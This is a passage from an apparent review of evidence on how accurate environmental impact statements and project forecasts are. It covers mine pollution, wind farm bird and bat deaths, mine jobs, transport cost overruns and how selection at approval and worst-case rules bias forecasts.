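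To find out why the forecasts failed, the team looked for the causes of pollution at each mine. Mitigation failed at 16 of the 25. Assessors had misjudged the chemistry of the rock at 11, and the movement or amount of water at six. These groups overlap, but the team named the mines in each one, so it is possible to separate them:

| Cause | Mines |
|---|---|
| Failed mitigation only | 7 |
| Failed mitigation and wrong site characterisation | 9 |
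| Wrong site characterisation only | 2 |

The most common mitigation failure, at nine mines, was a leaking liner, a failed embankment or a spill of tailings, the waste left after processing ore. At four mines, which may include some of the same ones, operators tried unsuccessfully to separate acid-forming rock from other rock or to neutralise it by mixing the two. The errors in site characterisation had more varied causes. Some consultants tested samples that did not represent the rock the company later mined. Others had no long-term test results when mining began. At Zortman and Landusky in Montana, consultants underestimated the size of storms.

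It is hard to say whether engineering or forecasting failed at the nine mines with both problems. An engineer who believes the rock is harmless will not design a waste heap to contain acid. If acid then escapes, the mitigation has failed, but the original mistake may have been made earlier, in the laboratory. Nine of the 25 mines developed acid drainage, and for eight of them the consultants had initially rated the potential as low or provided no information about it.

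A mine's closeness to surface water and its potential to release acid or other contaminants seem to have been a better guide to surface-water pollution than the final forecast. Of the 13 mines close to surface water with a moderate or high contaminant potential, 11 broke the surface-water standards, compared with four of the other 12. But this comparison benefits from hindsight, because the team used the highest potential recorded in any of a mine's statements, and some of those statements were written after the pollution had appeared.

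### Birds and bats at wind farms

Officials know that wind turbines kill some birds, and they want to avoid the sites where turbines would kill the most. So a useful forecast of bird deaths must at least rank the sites correctly, even if it gets the number of deaths wrong.

In *Weak relationship between risk assessment studies and recorded mortality in wind farms*, Ferrer, de Lucas and colleagues tested this near the Strait of Gibraltar in southern Spain, where huge numbers of birds migrate between Europe and Africa. In 1999 and 2000, observers spent more than 7,000 hours counting birds at 53 proposed wind farm sites. Assessors combined the counts with information about nests, endangered species and species prone to collisions, and planning authorities sorted the sites into three levels of risk. The authorities approved 20 sites, most of them at the lowest level.

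The 20 farms, with 252 turbines in all, started operating between 2005 and 2008. Observers searched around the turbines every day and found 596 dead birds, including 138 griffon vultures. Ferrer and colleagues compared the farms' ranking before construction with their ranking by deaths per turbine. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

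| Measure before construction | Deaths compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All birds seen per hour | All birds | −0.12 |
| Collision risk index | All birds | −0.29 |
| Raptors seen per hour | Raptors | −0.38 |
| Kestrels seen per hour | Kestrels | 0.40 |
| Vultures seen per hour | Vultures | 0.44 |

None of these was statistically significant, although the figure for vultures came very close. The official index did not help rank the approved farms, but counts of a single species may have helped a little.

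The assessors had assumed that deaths would rise in proportion to the number of birds seen at a site. But soaring birds follow air currents, which depend on the shape of the land, so a turbine in the path of a current can kill more birds at a site with few birds than a turbine outside one kills at a site with many. Raptor deaths varied about twice as much between turbines on the same farm as between farms. The assessors could not have forecast differences between turbines, because the developers had not yet decided where each one would stand.

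The study may have found no correlation because the authorities had already rejected the most dangerous sites, leaving too little difference among the rest. Ferrer and colleagues reject this explanation because the vulture and kestrel counts at approved and rejected sites overlapped widely, and deaths at the approved farms were among the highest ever recorded. Their argument is reasonable for vultures but weaker for raptors in general, since observers had seen 7.9 an hour at the average rejected site and only 3.8 at the average approved one. With only 20 farms, the study could also have missed a moderate relationship. The counts may therefore have helped officials avoid some very dangerous sites, even though officials could not use them to rank the rest.

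Lintott, Richardson and colleagues published a similar test in 2016, *Ecological impact assessments fail to reduce risk of bat casualties*. They searched for dead bats at 46 UK wind farms and could obtain the ecological assessments for 29 of them. In 18 of these, the assessors had either decided that a bat survey was unnecessary or concluded that the farm would have no significant effect on protected species. Bats died at half of those 18 sites, at rates of one to 64 a month between July and October.

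Not all nine are clear errors. One death a month might not significantly affect the local bats, though it is hard to say the same of 64. The sites' ranking by expected risk had a correlation of 0.36 with their ranking by deaths, so the assessments contained some information, but too little to rely on for any one site.

The assessors may have measured the wrong conditions. They usually record bats from the ground, well below the blades, and always before the turbines are built. Bats may behave differently once the turbines are running. Fiona Mathews, who co-wrote the study, suggested in a University of Exeter news item investigating whether bats fly towards turbines in search of insects, or switch off their sonar at blade height. If turbines attract bats, even a perfect survey of the empty site would underestimate the deaths.

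Lintott and colleagues also argue that mitigation failed at the sites where assessors recognised a significant risk, one of which had the highest bat death rate in the study. The measures did not make that site safe, but the study had no comparable site without them, so they may still have saved some bats.

### Jobs and taxes from mines in British Columbia

Impact statements forecast benefits as well as harm, and officials often approve a damaging project because they expect the benefits to be worth it. Collard, Dempsey and colleagues (2023), in *Years late and millions short*, checked the benefits of three coal mines in the habitat of endangered caribou in British Columbia. The mines had produced 59% of the forecast employment and 34% of the forecast corporate tax. Allan, Bode and colleagues (2020), in *Who Benefits from Caribou Decline?*, an earlier report by four of the same researchers,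 gives the totals:

| 1999–2019 | Forecast | Actual | Actual as share of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment (person-years) | 12,245 | 7,260 | 59% |
| Corporate tax (millions of Canadian dollars) | 250 | 86 | 34% |
| Coal (millions of tonnes) | 84 | 31 | 37% |

A person-year is one job for one year. The forecasts assumed that the mines would run steadily, but on average the mines were idle almost a third of the time. This was because owners closed them when coal prices fell and reopened them when prices recovered. Willow Creek, the first of the three to gain approval, also opened years late.

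The main mistake was in how much coal the companies would mine. Forecasters also underestimated how many workers it takes to mine a given amount of coal. Their forecasts imply 146 person-years per million tonnes, but the actual figure was 234. *Accountability and Transparency in British Columbia's Mining Sector* (Al Bouchi, Collard and Dempsey, 2025) reports that economic forecasts for mines in the province tend to leave out price risk, and recommends giving a range instead of a single figure.

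The tax result is less certain than the employment result. The environmental assessment for the Wolverine mine gave no tax figure, so the researchers used C$123 million from a separate technical report, which is about half the total they describe as promised. The result also depends heavily on when the audit ended. An audit ending in 2016 would have put the tax at 0% of the forecast. By then the companies had paid no net corporate tax, because the government had refunded an earlier payment after they made losses. All C$86 million was paid in the next three years, under a new owner.

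The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a think tank, published the 2020 report as part of a project investigating the power of the fossil fuel industry. According to CTV News' *B.C. coal mines' economic impact overstated, thwarting environmental analysis*, the province's mining association dismissed the findings on the three mines as "outdated" and inaccurate. More recent data could change the job totals, but not the fact that the jobs arrived later than forecast.

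*Does regulation delay mines?* (2024), a wider audit by some of the same researchers, suggests that the three mines were not unusual. It covers 27 mines of various kinds that the province had approved since 1995, 13 of which had never operated. Across the mines with enough data, output was 77% below forecast and employment 88% below. Most of this gap came from the mines that never opened, whose output and employment counted as zero. Among mines that did open, output was on average 49% below forecast (based on 11 mines) and employment 47% below (based on only four).

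Results varied widely around those averages. Three of the 11 mines came within 6% of their forecast output, and one copper and gold mine, Mount Milligan, employed 11% more people than forecast. If a mine opened late, the audit counted the missing years as zero and excluded anything produced after the forecast closing date. A mine could therefore dig up all the coal in its plan and still score poorly. This method is fair to a town that needed the jobs in 2005, but it doesn't distinguish late benefits from those that never came.

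### Construction noise from offshore wind farms

Offshore wind farms are the opposite case. Builders often fix turbines to the seabed by hammering in steel tubes called piles, and the noise disturbs porpoises and other marine mammals. A turbine can stand on one large monopile or on a frame held down by three or four smaller pin piles. The developer might not choose between these until years after submitting the assessment.

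UK developers therefore ask for permission to build anything within a range of designs, and assess the one expected to do the most harm. *Offshore Wind Farm Cumulative Effects Assessments* (Sinclair, 2026) compared these worst cases with what developers built at 12 UK farms between 2017 and 2025. On average, developers installed 49% of the turbines and hammered in 12% of the piles they had assessed.

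Fewer, more powerful turbines explain part of the difference. Turbine technology changed a great deal in the six and a half years that passed, on average, between the application and the first foundations. The choice of foundation explains much of the rest. At one farm, the assessment allowed for 1,440 pin piles under the turbines, but the developer installed 165 monopiles. Another developer drilled its foundations into place and did no hammering.

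The 12% probably overstates the fall in disturbance, because a monopile is much bigger than a pin pile and takes longer to install. Days with hammering are a better measure. Sinclair's figures for the 12 farms total about 6,500 days in the worst cases and about 1,000 in practice, or 16%, although Sinclair had to estimate the days for several assessments. This still only compares construction plans with construction records. Sinclair did not measure how the porpoises reacted, so the figures cannot show whether the assessors were right about the harm from a given amount of noise.

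The worst case also failed to cover the timing. According to the assessments, six or seven of the farms would be installing foundations in every year from 2016 to 2021, but there were never more than three at once. In 2024 and 2025, when the assessments showed no such work at any of the 12 farms, three were hammering in foundations each year. Someone using the assessments to add up the noise from several projects would have overestimated it for the first period and underestimated it for the second.

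### The project that officials assess is often not the one that gets built

Designs changed at the offshore farms, as the Aberdeen team had found at Redcar, but on a larger scale. The Spanish developers had not decided where to put their turbines, and almost half of the 27 mines in British Columbia had never opened. In each case, a forecast could be wrong even if the assessor understood the environment perfectly.

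These changes do not always reduce harm and benefit together. If a company never opens a mine, the province gets none of the promised jobs, but most of the forecast pollution never reaches the river either. An audit that counts only the missing jobs will make the original decision look worse than it was. The caribou mines are more troubling because they opened and then stood idle for long periods, when the benefits stopped but the pits still occupied habitat.

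### Is there a general direction of error?

These audits do not support a general claim that impact statements understate harm. The direction depended on the kind of figure the authors had to produce:

| Effect | What the forecast assumed | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| Mine water | Mitigation would keep pollution within the standards | Harm too low |
| Birds | Deaths would follow the number of birds seen | Sites in the wrong order |
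| Bats | Conditions before construction would show the risk | Harm too low at many sites rated safe |
| Mine jobs and taxes | The mine would open on time and run steadily | Benefit too high |
| Offshore piling | The developer would build the most harmful design | Harm too high |

The first and last rows are almost opposites. The mine statements had to forecast acceptable water quality to get approval, so the actual water quality could only match the forecast or be worse. The offshore developers had to assess the worst design they might build, so they could only build as much as forecast or less. The job forecasts had a similar imbalance because they assumed a mine running at its planned rate, and a mine can produce nothing for three years more easily than it can produce twice what its equipment can handle. The proposer's interest in approval may have made some of these errors larger, but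 they could have occurred without it.

The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that outcomes tend to be worse than forecast when a favourable forecast depends on something going to plan for many years, such as a liner staying intact or a coal price staying high. This would also fit Buckley's finding that errors were larger where the effect was worse than forecast. But researchers may choose to audit effects they already suspect, and organisations critical of the industry funded or published work on two of these five subjects. Five audits are also too few to show how common such errors are across all impact statements.

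Like the broader audits, these five used tests too different to rank the effects by forecast accuracy. They do suggest that effects are harder to forecast when they depend on animal behaviour, slow chemical reactions, commodity prices or mitigation that has to keep working for years. Forecasts were more accurate when the effect followed directly from construction, like the dust and cleared vegetation at the Eskom power stations, or when the proposer controlled the result, as with US agencies carrying out the mitigation they had promised. It is still harder to forecast whether mitigation will work than whether it will be carried out.

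An official therefore can't correct impact statements by adding a fixed margin to every forecast of harm. Doubling the figures might have given a better warning about mine water, but it would have made the offshore construction forecasts, already several times too high, even less accurate. Before adjusting a figure, the official needs to know whether it is a best estimate, a worst case or a result that depends on mitigation.

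## Why do forecasts written for approval err in one direction?

When a favourable forecast helps to win approval, forecasts tend to favour the project. Forecasters may honestly be too optimistic, or they may misstate what they believe. Selecting projects with favourable forecasts can produce the same error even if every forecaster is honest. Rules that require worst-case forecasts have the opposite effect. In the largest samples, which come from transport projects, forecasts show a strong tendency to underestimate costs and overestimate rail passengers, but these samples don't show how much each cause contributes.

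In principle, the four causes would leave different evidence:

| Cause | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Honest optimism | Forecasters privately believe the published figures, which are too favourable even for projects that officials reject |
| Deliberate misstatement | Forecasters' private estimates are less favourable than the published ones |
| Selection at approval | Forecasts are right on average across all candidates, but too favourable for the approved ones |
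| Worst-case rules | Published figures are too unfavourable, and the forecasters' own best estimates are closer to the outcome |

Researchers rarely see private estimates and never see the outcomes of rejected projects, so they have had to rely on averages, comparisons between project types and a few interviews.

### Costs and traffic in transport projects

*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the construction costs of 258 transport projects with the estimates available when officials decided to build. Adjusted for inflation, costs were 28% above the estimates on average, and 86% of the projects cost more than estimated. *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2005) compared traffic in the first year of operation with the forecasts available at the same stage. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*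 (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) covered 2,062 public projects in 104 countries, including dams, power plants and buildings, but only 327 had data on both costs and benefits.

| Published | Forecast | Projects | Average outcome compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Construction cost | 258 | 28% higher (rail 45%, bridges and tunnels 34%, roads 20%) |
| 2005 | Rail passengers | 25 | 51% lower |
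| 2005 | Road traffic | 183 | 9.5% higher |
| 2021 | Cost, eight types of project | 2,062 in the whole collection | From 24% higher (roads) to 85% higher (dams) |
| 2021 | Rail passengers | Part of the same collection | 34% lower |

The 51% leaves out two German rail lines with unusually high traffic. Including them reduces the shortfall to about 40%.

Half of the road traffic forecasts missed by more than 20%, but they were not consistently too high or too low. In a newer collection of 1,291 road projects in the United States and northern Europe, traffic was on average 6% below forecast. Without the high unemployment of 2008 to 2014, it would have been about 1% above forecast. A single event that few forecasters expected can therefore shift the average error of a whole sample in one direction.

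The contrast between rail and road may reflect how governments pay for them. In the United States, a formula distributes most federal highway money among the states, while cities compete for rail grants. A rail promoter therefore gains more from a flattering forecast. But stiffer competition also means officials rely more on the forecasts when choosing projects, so the forecasts for approved rail projects would look worse even if they were all honest.

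### Optimism or deliberate misstatement?

In 2002 Flyvbjerg and colleagues concluded that lying best explained why cost forecasts were too low. They argued that honest mistakes would fall on both sides of the true cost and shrink as forecasters gained experience, but the underestimates had not shrunk in 70 years. They also rejected optimism as an explanation, because a whole profession would surely have learned from its disappointments.

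The argument about learning depends on forecasters finding out how wrong they were. A railway may open ten years after the forecast, when the forecaster has moved to another job, so optimism could last a long time.

Interviews give more direct evidence. Martin Wachs, an American planning researcher, spoke to officials, consultants and planners who had worked on US transit projects. In case after case, they described having to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. One planner had repeatedly lowered a project's cost forecast and raised its passenger forecast because a local politician wanted it built. Some forecasters said they kept estimates low to discourage contractors from wasting taxpayers' money. Flyvbjerg and colleagues point out that a low estimate can also waste that money by making a poor project look worthwhile. The interviews establish that deliberate misstatement happens,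 but they cover too few projects to show how common it is.

For the traffic study, Flyvbjerg and colleagues collected explanations for the forecast errors in 234 projects. Deliberately slanted forecasts were the second most common explanation for rail, but not a main one for roads. The explanations came from both project managers and researchers, and the data don't always show which. This matters because a manager's admission that a forecast was slanted is stronger evidence than an outsider's suspicion.

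By 2021 Flyvbjerg had shifted his emphasis. Flyvbjerg and Bester describe a chief executive who blamed the extra cost of a high-speed railway on delays, difficult ground and rising prices. They replied that the company had been optimistic about all three, unless it had misrepresented them on purpose. The railway would have cost the same either way, so researchers cannot distinguish optimism from deliberate misrepresentation using cost data alone, even data on 2,062 projects.

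Honest error and deliberate understatement can also occur in the same project. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, describe the failed French attempt to dig a canal across Panama in the 1880s. The engineers honestly underestimated the cost because their experience at Suez had misled them. Once the difficulties were clear, the company's leaders refused to revise the figures because they feared the share price would collapse.

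### How selection makes honest forecasts look biased

Suppose that many proposed projects would cause an average of 50 units of harm each, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10, so about two-thirds of them would cause between 40 and 60 units. Honest forecasters estimate the harm from each project, with errors that average zero and also have a standard deviation of 10. Officials approve every project with a forecast of 50 or less.

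The forecasts vary more than the harm itself because they contain both the real differences between projects and the errors. When two sources of variation are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add. The variance of the forecasts is 10² + 10² = 200, so their standard deviation is √200, or 14.14.

If harm and errors both follow the usual bell curve, the forecasts in the lower half average 0.798 standard deviations below the middle. The average forecast for an approved project is therefore:

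50 − 0.798 × 14.14 = 38.7

Real differences between projects supply 100 of the 200 units of variance. So when a forecast is below 50, on average half of the distance is real and half is error. Approved forecasts average 11.28 below 50, but the actual harm is only half as far below:

50 − 11.28 / 2 = 44.4

The approved projects cause about 15% more harm than forecast, and three-quarters of them exceed their forecasts, though nobody was biased. The rejected projects would have caused less harm than forecast, an average of 55.6 rather than 61.3.

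Changing the assumptions one at a time gives these results:

| Forecasts and approval rule | Share approved | Average forecast | Average actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest forecasts, approve everything | 100% | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Honest forecasts, approve at 50 or less | 50% | 38.7 | 44.4 |
| Honest forecasts, approve at 40 or less | 24% | 31.7 | 40.8 |
| Every proposer takes off 10, approve at 50 or less | 76% | 34.2 | 47.1 |
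| A rule adds 10 to every forecast, approve at 50 or less | 24% | 41.7 | 40.8 |

A stricter limit makes the forecasts look less accurate, since a project needs a more favorable error to pass, but it reduces the actual harm. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, proved both points for a much wider range of cases. Deliberate misstatement does more damage, because when every proposer takes 10 off the honest figure, more projects pass and they are worse on average.

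In a reply to Flyvbjerg, Eliasson and Fosgerau took 461 candidate projects for Sweden's 2010–2021 transport plan, treated the listed costs and benefits as true, and added unbiased random errors. A computer then chose the 100 projects with the best apparent ratio of benefits to costs. The chosen projects went over budget by about 15% on average when the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, and by about 30% when it was 50%. The 21 studies of real overruns that they cite found averages between 0% and 50%, so selection alone could produce overruns of a realistic size.

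Selection could also explain how often projects go over budget. In the numerical example, if officials approved only the best 28% of projects, 86% of them would turn out worse than forecast, the same share as in Flyvbjerg's 2002 data. But this assumes the forecast errors are as large as the real differences between projects. Selection also requires officials to use the forecasts, and some of the studies Eliasson and Fosgerau cited found little sign that benefit-cost ratios affected decisions. Eliasson and Fosgerau answer that cost, at least, nearly always affects decisions, because money is scarce.

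Eliasson and Fosgerau accept that there is substantial evidence that promoters deceive officials. To test for selection, they propose checking whether the projects with the best actual results had the smallest forecasting errors. But deception could produce the same pattern, because promoters of weak projects have the most reason to exaggerate. A better test would use projects that went ahead regardless of their forecasts. Selection could not bias that group, so any average error in its forecasts would need another explanation.

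Selection can also begin before an official sees the plan. Harrington and colleagues describe a model in which an engineer has several options for each part of a project and picks the one that seems cheapest. Even if the estimates are unbiased, the engineer will tend to choose options whose cost was underestimated, and the total will be too low.

### Which estimate should count?

The size of a cost overrun also depends on which estimate the auditor starts from. In *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, Eliasson (2024) followed Swedish road and rail projects from their first appearance in the national plan. Adjusted for construction prices, the average estimate rose by almost 60% before a project was ready to start. In a partly overlapping set of 276 finished projects, the final cost was on average only 4% above the estimate at the formal go-ahead. But the government rarely cancels a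 project once it is in the plan, so the real decision often rests on the early estimate. Eliasson, who is affiliated with the agency that plans these projects, therefore does not treat the 4% as a success.

Rare cancellation may also help explain why the last estimates were so accurate. If nearly every project passes the final check, that check involves little selection and therefore causes little selection bias.

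Part of the 60% comes from changes to the projects, such as extra features or higher standards, so the first estimate and the final cost may be for different designs. Los Angeles, for example, added safer crossings, better pavements and new fences to its Blue Line. Flyvbjerg and colleagues say promoters sometimes leave such items out on purpose and add them after approval, a practice known as "salami tactics". An auditor could tell this from a genuine change of mind only by knowing whether the promoter expected the extra items from the start.

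The Swedish cost increases were also very uneven. Half of the projects became cheaper or rose in cost by 20% or less, while a minority rose enormously. Eliasson suggests the early figures were close to the most likely cost of each project. When a few projects go very badly wrong, the most likely cost is lower than the average cost, so a planner who always quotes the most likely cost will underestimate the total.

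Promoters can take this further by assuming that nothing will go wrong, which the World Bank calls the EGAP principle ("everything goes according to plan"). The Channel Tunnel's 1987 prospectus described 10% as a reasonable allowance for unforeseen costs, but the tunnel cost about twice the forecast.

### Regulators' forecasts were often too high

Before issuing a new rule, US regulators often estimate what it will cost the firms that have to comply. Harrington and colleagues compared these forecasts with later costs for 25 environmental and workplace safety rules. The forecast of total cost was too high for 12 rules, too low for two, and about right for five, which generally meant that the later figure was within 25% of the forecast. The other six had no clear result. Overestimates were more common even though a regulator that wants its rule adopted has a reason to make the cost look low.

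Some of these costs were lower because firms found cheaper ways to comply. Analysts had assumed that scrubbers, which clean the exhaust of coal-fired power stations, would remove 80–85% of the sulphur dioxide, but they typically removed about 95%. Other costs were lower partly because firms did not comply as fully as expected, which meant that the rules also achieved less.

The benefit forecasts could therefore be too high as well. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that later reviews by Resources for the Future, the research group behind the 25-rule study, found that regulators had overestimated benefits by at least 25% for 10 of 22 rules and underestimated them for six. Regulators thus tended to overestimate both benefits, which favours approval, and costs, which counts against it, so they were not simply more cautious than railway promoters.

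Simpson (2011), in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, argues that even cost forecasts that are too high more often than too low may not be biased. If nine rules out of ten cost $90 million and the tenth costs $190 million, the average is $100 million. An agency that forecasts $100 million for every rule is then right on average but too high nine times out of ten. Simpson worked at the Environmental Protection Agency, which wrote many of the forecasts.

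Averaging the ratio of forecast to actual cost can mislead too. If a rule is equally likely to cost $50 million or $150 million, an unbiased forecast is $100 million. The ratio will then be either 2 or 0.67, for an average of 1.33, so the agency seems to overestimate by a third. Simpson used a method that avoids both problems and found no clear bias in 18 pairs of forecast and later costs, but with so few pairs the test could easily have missed a bias. Simpson also cites a larger government review of 40 rules, in which 16 forecasts were too high, 12 too low and 12 about right.

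Opposition may explain part of the difference between regulatory and transport forecasts. A railway agency and its contractors both want the railway, so neither has much reason to challenge a low cost estimate. The firms that must pay for a new regulation usually don't want it, so they complain if the regulator's estimate is too low but have no such reason to correct one that is too high. Industry's own estimates err further on the high side. Simpson cites a study of 12 rules, focused on industry forecasts, in which every forecast was too high and 11 were more than double the later cost.

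### When the rules ask for a worst case

Some forecasts are too high because the law encourages high estimates. Harrington and colleagues note that several US environmental laws favour estimating the maximum cost rather than the average. Regulators often also have to identify a way for firms to comply, so they can't easily count on technology that hasn't been invented yet. Assessing worst-case designs similarly inflated UK offshore wind developers' construction forecasts.

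A worst-case rule can hide the selection effect. In the last row of the table above, the rule adds 10 to every honest forecast while officials keep the limit at 50. The approved projects are forecast to cause an average of 41.7 units of harm and actually cause 40.8. An auditor would find almost no average error and might conclude that the forecasters were very accurate, when two large errors had nearly cancelled out. Officials would also have rejected about half of the projects they would have approved on the honest forecasts.

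The margin varies between projects, so officials cannot allow for it just by raising the limit to 60 for all of them. A developer who has not chosen between several foundations has to assume the noisiest, while one who has settled on a quiet design does not. The first project's forecast will show more noise even if both developers build the same design. Harrington and colleagues suggest that agencies publish a best estimate next to the maximum, which would let officials see the size of the margin.

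### Why it matters who pays the forecaster

A developer who pays for the forecast usually also chooses the forecaster, and this choice can bias the forecast even if every consultant is honest. Suppose five consultants would each estimate a project's harm with the same standard deviation of error as before, 10 units. If the true harm is 50 and the developer can tell whose estimate will be lowest and hires that consultant, the official will receive a forecast of about 38 on average, which is 12 units too low.

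Developers may know consultants' habits from earlier projects and give less work to those who are regularly pessimistic. This could favour optimistic consultants even though few developers would commission several studies to find the most flattering one, and even if no consultant changes a figure to please a client.

Payment can also affect the forecast. EIANZ notes that conscious or unconscious bias can enter when practitioners choose a model or its assumptions, and that they may leave uncertainty out of their reports to appear confident and avoid challenge. When two assumptions are equally defensible, a consultant who hopes for another contract has a reason to choose the one the client prefers. An auditor might then find a series of reasonable choices that all favour the project, but no false statements.

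None of the transport or regulatory studies isolates the effect of payment, because the projects also differed in how they competed for funding and who opposed them. The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that changed who paid pollution auditors, who measure emissions rather than forecast them.

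## What do impact statements leave out or leave vague?

Many impact statements don't tell officials how far off a forecast might be, or whether a promised mitigation measure has worked before. Few properly analyze the combined effects of several projects. Some forecasts assume that people or animals will behave in ways they turn out not to, and some statements omit an effect altogether. Auditors have found few complete omissions, but their methods would miss many of them.

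### An effect that nobody forecast

The impact statement for Romeriksporten, a railway tunnel near Oslo, mentioned that water might leak into the tunnel but did not forecast how a leak would affect the land above. Far more water leaked in than the statement had suggested, and the drainage caused serious problems at the surface. Nobody had planned to monitor the groundwater and bogs or prepared measures to protect them.

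Aud Tennøy, Jens Kværner and Karl Idar Gjerstad describe the tunnel in a study of 22 Norwegian cases, a chapter in Tesli, Thomassen and Sørensen's 2006 book on the quality of Norwegian impact statements, *Kvaliteten på norske konsekvensutredninger*. They attribute the omission to misjudgement, or to a lack of knowledge about how causes in one field have effects in another. For example, an engineer who can calculate a leak may not know whether it will dry out a bog.

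The Grualia–Bruvoll road tunnel, built nearby a little later, also leaked heavily. But its builders had a monitoring programme and a plan for dealing with leaks, and sealing cut the leakage to less than half the recommended maximum. Tennøy and colleagues take this as evidence that telling decision-makers about uncertainty helps. However, this tunnel had no impact statement, and by the team's own coding, its decision document did not mention uncertainty. The warning more likely came from the trouble at Romeriksporten.

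### Several projects at once

In 1999 consultants assessed a new chairlift and ski runs at Marmot Basin, in Canada's Jasper National Park. They noted concern about losing old-growth forest, but nobody had measured the age of the trees in the study area. The consultants argued that the species was abundant elsewhere, so felling a small number would have only a local impact. Lees, Jaeger and colleagues point out in *Analysis of uncertainty consideration in environmental assessment* that the consultants did not consider how other projects might affect the region's forests. The argument may be sound for one ski area, but consultants for every later project could use it too.

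The European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada all require planners of major projects to consider cumulative effects, according to *Managing the effects of multiple stressors on wildlife populations in their ecosystems*. The requirement has not produced much analysis. In *Scientific shortcomings in environmental impact statements internationally*, Singh, Lerner and colleagues (2020) reviewed 68 statements, most begun between 2012 and 2015, from British Columbia, California, the Mexican state of Veracruz, Brazil, England and Wales, Queensland and New Zealand. They checked whether assessors had considered how effects combine, because two pressures on a fish population can together do more or less damage than the sum of their separate effects.

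| Treatment of cumulative effects | Share of the 68 statements |
|---|---|
| Considered totals greater or smaller than the sum | 4% |
| Considered only effects that add up | 15% |
| Described a method, but not how effects combine | 53% |
| Described no method | 28% |

Assessors who described a method usually looked for overlap between the areas that different projects would disturb. None of the 68 statements offered extra mitigation for cumulative effects. This gap comes partly from assessing projects one at a time, since a developer can't do much about a neighbour's mine.

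Separate impact statements for projects in the same area could each include forecasts of jobs for the same people. A government can instead assess the projects together. British Columbia commissioned G.E. Bridges & Associates' *Northwest BC Mining Projects Socio Economic Impact Assessment* (2005), which covered three proposed mines in the territory of the Tahltan, an Indigenous nation. The consultants concluded that one mine might significantly affect the small Tahltan communities, but that a second or third would add less because the communities could supply only a limited number of workers.

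### Red Chris: the jobs came, but the households settled elsewhere

One of the three was Red Chris, a copper and gold mine near the Tahltan village of Iskut. At the 2026 conference of the International Association for Impact Assessment, Paredes and Bedford compared the mine's 2005 social forecast with what followed (*Understanding What Works and What Doesn't to Improve Decision Making*).

The assessors had expected jobs at the mine to keep Tahltan workers in their communities or bring them home. They predicted that returning families would at first put pressure on housing, schools and social services, but that after mitigation the communities would have "more community services", "increased housing stock" and "a healthier population".

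The mine created jobs, but employees worked on a rotating roster and travelled from pickup points in Smithers, Prince George, Kelowna and Vancouver. Many households found it more practical to live in a larger centre, where housing, schools and health care were easier to find. Residents, pupils and demand for services therefore moved away from the communities that were expected to gain.

An auditor who counted only Tahltan employees could have marked the forecast as accurate. The forecast's next step, which depended on where families chose to live, was wrong. The mine's own travel arrangements influenced that choice, and one mitigation measure, publicising the lack of housing on the reserve, may have discouraged people from returning. Animals can also make a forecast wrong by responding to the project, as bats would if running turbines attracted them.

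Paredes and Bedford, who work in consulting and mining, explain how the forecast failed but don't say how many households settled elsewhere, so readers can't tell from their account how large the error was. There were reasons to doubt the forecast in 2005. G.E. Bridges & Associates reported that 60% to 80% of Tahltan members already lived off their reserves. Yet some people in the area feared that so many outsiders would settle near the mine that the Tahltan would become a minority in their own territory.

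The Tahltan now also assess the mine themselves. For a proposed underground expansion, Tahltan Central Government's *Tahltan Risk Assessment* (2026) covers seven areas, including the communities and cumulative effects in the wider region.

### Making the forecast testable

"A healthier population" could describe almost any outcome, much like the 64 vague forecasts in Culhane's American audit. The hope behind it, that people would return, is easier to test. An assessor in 2005 could have written:

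> There is a 60% chance that the first national census held at least five years after the mine opens will count 310 or more people on the Iskut 6 reserve, compared with 283 in 2001.

The 283 is the real census figure, while the 310 and the 60% are invented for illustration. The sentence contains a quantity, a place, a date, a probability and a method of measurement, so anyone with the census could score it. A count of 320 would give a squared error of (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16, and a count of 290 would give 0.6² = 0.36.

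A population forecast needs to define the place by a fixed boundary. Between 1996 and 2001, the count for the reserves at Telegraph Creek, another Tahltan community, fell from 234 to 83, while the count for a reserve called Guhthe Tah rose from zero to 140, probably because the census changed how it divided the area. Someone who checked only the Telegraph Creek count would report a 65% drop, but the combined count fell by 5%.

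The population of Iskut could also grow for reasons unrelated to the mine. A second forecast would help, such as a 60% chance that a household survey will find at least 40 mine employees whose main home is in Iskut on census day. If the mine hired plenty of Tahltan workers but few of them lived in Iskut, the auditor would know which step had failed.

Paredes and Bedford suggest similar tests for other social promises. For a training scheme, an auditor would check how many trainees got and kept jobs, as well as how many attended. For a promise to buy from local firms, the auditor would check who owned the firms and where their employees lived.

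### Uncertainty that never reached the officials

Before Norway's national hospital, Rikshospitalet, moved to a new site in Oslo, planners forecast that a new tram line would help public transport carry more than 50% of travellers. The actual share was below 42%. Tennøy and colleagues found that the 50% was more a goal than a forecast, and that several specialists had little faith in it. The planners provided far more parking than the forecast justified, probably because they did not trust it either, and the parking probably encouraged people to drive. The technical report hinted at the uncertainty, but the impact statement and the decision document did not mention it.

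The error was not especially large, and the team classed the forecast as "nearly accurate". But officials reading the decision document could not have known that specialists doubted the figure.

The same loss of information occurred across the 22 cases. Specialists first write technical reports, which assessors condense into an impact statement, and officials then receive a shorter document on which to base their decision. The team coded how well each document covered uncertainty and the data and assumptions behind the forecasts:

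| Document | No mention of uncertainty | Data and assumptions described fairly well |
|---|---|---|
| Technical reports | 15% | 70% |
| Impact statements | 59% | 25% |
| Decision documents | 58% | 17% |

These percentages are approximate. The team chose cases mainly because documents were available, counted some projects more than once to cover different effects, and describes its coding as rough. Still, the percentages fall sharply after the technical reports.

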